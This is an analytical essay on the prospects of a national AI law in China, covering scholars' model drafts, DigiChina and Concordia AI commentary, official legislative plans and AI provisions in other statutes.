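In his introduction to the forum, Webster warned that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into official legislation but sometimes falter. He gave the example of the Personal Information Protection Law. In 2003 the State Council's informatization office commissioned a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, including Zhou Hanhua, to study the subject. The team finished a draft in 2005, but the government did not release an official draft until 2020, and the law passed in 2021. According to Webster, technology and law had changed so much by then that little of the 2005 draft is visible in the final text.

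Zhou Hanhua gave two reasons for the delay. A government reorganisation in 2008 moved responsibility to a bureau under a ministry, where the effort had less drive behind it. The misuse of personal data also caused far less public trouble before about 2010. He said support for a law grew partly because of later cases such as that of Xu Yuyu, a young woman from a poor family who died after fraudsters used her personal information to steal her university tuition money. Zhou confirms the delay, but he was interviewed before the law passed, so the claim about how little of the draft survived is Webster's own.

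Some of this history fits AI well. The legislature spent years adding provisions on personal data to criminal, consumer and cybersecurity law before it passed a general statute, and AI has followed a similar path. The loss of official backing in 2008 has a milder parallel in 2025, when the State Council dropped the AI law from its plan. But the State Council's language included AI again within a year, and the legislature's staff kept working on the subject. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang Hongyu, the official who spoke on AI legislation in 2024, published an article on the subject in a Chinese journal.

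The government is also unlikely to need a scandal before it pays attention to AI, since the CAC has been regulating it for years. But the CAC's narrow rules could make a national law less likely by relieving some of the pressure for one.

The privacy law also suggests, though Webster did not say so, that the State Council's yearly plan would be a poor guide to an AI law's progress if that law took the same route. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the drafters as the office of the party's cyberspace commission and the Legislative Affairs Commission. The Council of Chairpersons then submitted the bill to the Standing Committee. After a long delay, the privacy law first appeared in the legislature's yearly plan in 2019 and passed only two years later.

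Webster's comparison is most persuasive as a warning against predicting the official law from the scholars' draft. It is less useful for judging whether the scholars will influence that law. Zhou Hanhua took part in both attempts at a privacy law, and an expert can carry ideas into a later draft even when the earlier wording is useless.

### The model law after 2023

Zhou Hui's team has kept revising its draft, which may keep it from becoming as outdated as the 2005 text. Version 1.1 followed in September 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) says that the drafters of 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation. They kept the negative list but separated its permits more clearly from ordinary registration, to spare companies unnecessary compliance work.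 Global Times reported new provisions on training data and protection for AI-generated work. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) also covers open-source AI, the gap Chen had pointed out.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, went further in the industry's favour. It proposes a "safe harbour" that would limit the liability of generative AI companies, along with tax incentives for smaller firms and rewards for open-source work. It also adds protection for whistleblowers. Hong Yanqing, a co-author, is the member of the CAC's standards committee who suggested how to recognise an "emotional interaction" with an AI companion. His participation shows how close scholars and regulators can be, though it does not make the draft official.

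The revisions have made the model law friendlier to business without changing its basic design, and all of them have kept the permits and the negative list. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who helped write version 3.0, describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, in contrast to a more flexible rival draft by other scholars.

### DigiChina's later forums

In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and called for faster work on laws, regulations and ethical guidelines. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session disagreed about how much his call would change. Scott Singer of Carnegie thought the session signalled "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that Xi might want safety rules sooner, but noted that the standards agencies already had detailed work plans and doubted that the speech would clearly speed them up.

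The State Council removed the AI law from its legislative plan the following month, so the speech was a poor guide to the law's prospects. Lawmakers did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law later that year. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article commits the state to supporting innovation and strengthening ethics and safety supervision, but does not set detailed duties for companies. The narrow rules on AI companions and ethics review, which would better fit Singer's forecast, were finalized a year after the session.

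DigiChina has published little on the national AI law in 2026. In June its home page featured work on open-weight models, AI agents and data transfers, but nothing new on the law. Its closest piece since then is a *Forum* on Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that Xi had called for new AI laws and regulations, and she expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies could release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw more official interest in safety, but wrote that China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models. None of the five contributors discussed the planned law or when a draft might appear. Less than two weeks after the conference ended, the planning agency promised to speed up work on the law.

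## Concordia AI's reports and its reading of the law's prospects

Concordia AI has followed the AI law since August 2023 through a newsletter and a series of reports titled *State of AI Safety in China*. Its coverage has been steadier than that of DigiChina, which publishes on the law when there is a text to translate or a speech to discuss.

*AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes the organisation as independent, with no funding from any government or political group. It promises to cover China's part in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". Concordia AI planned an issue roughly every two weeks but took more than three years to reach number 31, on 29 October 2026. Most items summarise the background and contents of a Chinese document, then give Concordia AI's own opinion in a separate paragraph headed "Implications".

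Concordia AI's reports are broader. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a set of 107 slides published that May, covers technical research, diplomacy, domestic policy, company practices, and expert and public opinion. Only two of its slides deal mainly with the national AI law. The first report, from October 2023, ran to about 160 pages, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with people attending that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. A third edition came out in 2025, and a fourth, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026.

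### Five layers of policy

Concordia AI sorts China's domestic policies into layers, which Ng described as running from harder measures, such as binding regulations, to softer, voluntary ones. The 2024 report has five layers: guidance from national leaders, national regulations and policies, ethics reviews for science and technology, voluntary standards, and local government policies. The AI law is in the first layer, along with the government's annual work report and leaders' visits to AI laboratories, presumably because there was no official text to list with the regulations.

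These layers mainly classify documents, which makes it easier to follow one concern across different kinds. Unlike Sheehan's funnel, which is a theory of how ideas become rules, they do not explain why officials adopted a measure.

Frontier risk, for example, was gaining ground in non-binding documents, while the binding rules dealt mainly with other problems. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a technical document on generative AI that mentioned deception, self-replication and help with weapons as "long-term" risks but didn't require companies to address them. AI Safety in China reported that the national standard based on this document omitted the reference. But TC260 discussed misuse and loss of control in a governance framework in September 2024, and by September 2026 it had reached version 3.0 of that framework.

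The layers are less useful for judging how much a document matters to companies, because standards are in the voluntary layer, even those that companies must in practice meet before launching a chatbot. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reported that companies must also give regulators access to the model before release, and that both the provincial and the national cyberspace authorities must approve it.

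### From a "forthcoming" law to an uncertain one

In August 2023, Concordia AI cautioned that a government body would write the actual AI law and revise it several times. It also noted that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where the first scholars' draft originated, was not generally considered a key influence on AI policy. The October 2023 report focused more on what the draft could add to existing tools. The scholars had proposed a licensing system for risky AI that would build on the algorithm registry, and Concordia AI thought officials could later direct such tools at frontier risks.

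The May 2024 report was the most confident, calling the law "forthcoming" and describing China as in the process of developing it. The State Council had listed the draft law again five days earlier, and there were other signs of official interest. An expert had called for faster work on the law at a seminar on AI held by the NPC Standing Committee. Officials from the Legislative Affairs Commission, the CAC, the foreign ministry and the science ministry had attended a meeting that discussed a second scholars' draft.

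By early 2025 Concordia AI was unsure about the timing of a first draft and had also become unsure about its "likelihood". This was partly because an official in the legislature had signalled a preference for using existing rules flexibly in July 2024. But in the same month the party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and Concordia AI wondered whether carrying out this instruction would move the law forward.

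After the State Council dropped the AI law from its plan in May 2025, Concordia AI wrote that the law was still "on the table" but not an urgent priority. In December, its *AI Safety in China #24* again described both the law's timing and its likelihood as uncertain. The tone changed in spring 2026, when *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported "strong momentum", referring to a wave of publications by legal scholars rather than government action. The issue does not mention the legislative plans of 11 May, so it probably came out before them. The brief that Concordia AI published on 15 October covered expert drafts of the law, among other topics. Less than three weeks later, the planning agency promised "foundational, comprehensive" legislation.

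Concordia AI avoided Sheehan's mistake of expecting a draft by 2024, but only because it called the law's prospects uncertain and gave no date, which made its forecast hard to prove wrong. It was more specific about the 2025 plan, arguing that the law's omission did not mean the project was over, as many people could have concluded. That reading has held up, because the State Council returned to comprehensive legislation a year later.

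### What Chinese scholars disagree about

The newsletter is also valuable because it summarizes arguments that Chinese scholars make in Chinese. These scholars disagree openly about whether China should have a general AI law soon.

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, responded to the 2025 plans in essays for People's Daily and Legal Daily. She argued that China's approach was evolving and had not stalled. She saw legislative plans as flexible and thought the new wording pointed to a strategy for the whole legal system instead of a rush to pass one statute. Under this strategy, lawmakers would add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, which could cover assisted driving. Regulators would keep issuing small, targeted rules, and comprehensive legislation would come eventually.

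Zhang had led the drafting of one of the proposed laws, so she had a reason to present the change optimistically. But her account was specific enough to check. The targeted rules on AI companions and ethics review did follow, and in 2026 the State Council again mentioned comprehensive legislation. She gave no timetable for comprehensive legislation, the step her critics doubt.

Zhou Hui, who led the Academy of Social Sciences draft, was less patient. In a long journal essay that Concordia AI summarised in December 2025, he called the existing mix of broad principles, sector-specific rules and low-ranking regulations fragmented, and said this led to weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority. He rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, because the risks are systemic. He also thought a law would help China influence global rules. He wanted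 the law to cover AI from design to retirement, and to stop both companies and public bodies from using the technology to expand their power improperly.

Zhou also took up warnings from AI scientists that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people and with the wrong goals, could threaten human survival. He proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This measure would follow the passage of a comprehensive law, which Zhou admitted Chinese legal scholars did not agree on.

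Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued the opposite, one saying that conditions were "not ripe" for unified legislation and the other that a systematic AI law was "not advisable". They objected that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Their publication in state media does not make this the government's position, and the State Council's plan a month later suggested the opposite.

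Everyone in this debate accepts that AI changes quickly, but they disagree about whether an outdated statute or a set of uncoordinated rules would be worse. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, reported that the growing number of AI disputes in court had increased demand for a comprehensive framework. Zhi Zhenfeng, however, sees court cases as experience that lawmakers should gather before they write one.

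The two leading drafters agree more than they appear to in their essays. In 2025 Zhou and Zhang Linghan co-wrote an article in *Science* with other experts, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they argued for harmonising and simplifying China's AI rules, possibly through a consolidated law. Companies could also support a statute for this reason.

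### Three more drafts by scholars

Zhang Linghan's group published its 96-article draft in March 2024. It would regulate most companies more lightly than the Academy of Social Sciences draft. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* points out that the draft has no negative list of AI that needs a permit and creates no new agency. The draft would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, according to the English translation hosted by Georgetown University (Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*).

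The draft has a category of "critical AI systems" instead of permits. Companies would have to register these systems with the government and test them every year for safety and security. The category includes AI in critical information infrastructure, systems with a large effect on people's lives or freedom, and foundation models above a "certain" but unspecified scale of computing power, parameters or use. A separate article covers general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as a system with broad cognitive abilities. Developers would have to keep it safe through value alignment (training it to act on human values) and report regular safety reviews.

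Zhang's draft is the more lenient one overall, but it might apply to a powerful general model more directly than the Academy's negative list would. However, it exempts free, open-source models altogether, and China's leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release many of their models openly.

Zhang later argued for a narrower exemption. In a May 2025 essay, she and her colleague He Jiaxin wrote that developers should qualify only if their models were non-profit, contained no backdoors and came with risk assessments and safeguards. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not be enough alone. Concordia AI doubted that developers could meet some of the conditions, such as monitoring how people use a model after downloading it.

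Scholars at Nanjing University published the "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026. The draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the two earlier drafts, and Article 2 leaves the details to lower-ranking instruments such as departmental rules. It is the first of four parallel laws that its lead author, Chen Kun, proposed the year before. The other three would cover risk, innovation and the public sector.

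The Nanjing draft bans some uses of AI, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors, large-scale unlawful discrimination and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It treats others as high-risk, such as AI used in courts, hiring, finance or healthcare, and systems capable of "social mobilization". The last category closely resembles the test for the CAC's algorithm registry. The draft also gives rights to people affected by AI and has four articles limiting how the state may use it. Sheehan found that the existing rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state, so these articles would add a protection those rules lack. The ban on surveillance would add less, since it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful.

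A short law partly answers the objection that legislation would be too rigid, because ministries could change the details without returning to the legislature. It might also be easier to agree on, but it would leave the hardest questions, such as which models need approval and which agency decides, to later laws and rules. The planning agency's phrase "foundational, comprehensive" fits this design better than the longer drafts, though that does not show that officials took the idea from Nanjing.

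Four law and legislation institutes at Zhejiang University released the latest draft, version 1.0, in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it protects users through specific provisions and also responds to complaints from companies. Companies had objected to duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on smaller firms. The Academy's team had moved in the same direction with its later versions.

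Since 2024, scholars have competed mainly over how to make a national law lighter or simpler. If an official draft comes out of this discussion, it will probably be easier on companies than the scholars' first draft. But Chinese officials may have concerns about control that scholars do not share, and those would not appear in the scholars' drafts.

### AI provisions in other laws

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. In November Concordia AI interpreted this as part of a broader strategy of embedding AI provisions in existing laws "rather than passing a new, standalone AI law".

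Article 20 only weakly supports that claim. It is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the state will do. As Concordia AI itself noted, the article creates no binding duties for developers. It therefore does not replace the parts of a general AI law that would affect companies, such as permits, liability or a division of powers between regulators.

The 2026 bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law is better evidence. It has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, and Zhang Linghan had named this law the year before as a natural place for AI provisions. Traffic law already governs drivers, accidents and the police who deal with them, so lawmakers can add automated driving to a system that has its own regulators and penalties. Few other uses of AI have a statute that suits them so well; a model that can write code, give medical advice and produce videos,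 for example, does not belong to any one sector.

These two cases support the view that AI provisions would enter other laws first, but not the stronger view that this would happen instead of a general law. In 2026 the State Council and the planning agency promised the two kinds of legislation together. China's privacy law also followed years of provisions in other statutes. Zhang's account, in which one kind of legislation follows the other, fits this record better than Concordia AI's remark of November 2025.

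### Access and its costs

Concordia AI is probably closer to Chinese standard-setters and companies than Carnegie or DigiChina is. Its staff attend meetings of the AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. They have also collected examples of good safety practice with a think tank under the industry ministry. The organisation wrote a framework with Shanghai AI Lab for managing frontier risks, according to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Tse. In spring 2026 TC260 admitted Concordia AI to its new working group on AI safety.

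This access helps Concordia AI notice things that outsiders could miss, such as which ministries came to discuss a scholars' draft. But it also means the organisation now reports on a committee it takes part in. In the newsletter issue that announced its admission, Concordia AI described a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents as a sign that governance was becoming more systematic. It disclosed its new role, and the judgement may well be right, but readers should look for a second opinion on TC260's work. The conflict matters less for the national law, because TC260 writes standards and has no part in passing statutes.

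Concordia AI's focus on frontier risk has a larger effect on how it presents the drafts. It wrote in 2023 that the Academy's model law was mostly about promoting innovation, but then devoted its analysis to frontier risks. Its headline on Zhou's 2025 essay was about halting AI development in extreme cases, although the item explained that this was not his main subject. Copyright, liability and the cost of compliance take up much more of the Chinese debate over the law than catastrophic risk does, but a reader who relied only on these summaries could think catastrophic risk was central.

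Concordia AI also wants China and other countries to cooperate on AI safety, and Tse has argued in a Time opinion piece that China takes the subject seriously and that the United States must too. But the newsletter has published evidence that weakens the claim about China. In December 2025 it reported that the industry ministry's think tank had given loss of control a "medium-low" priority. The same issue noted that discussion of frontier risk at China's main internet conference came mostly from experts and not yet from the political leadership.
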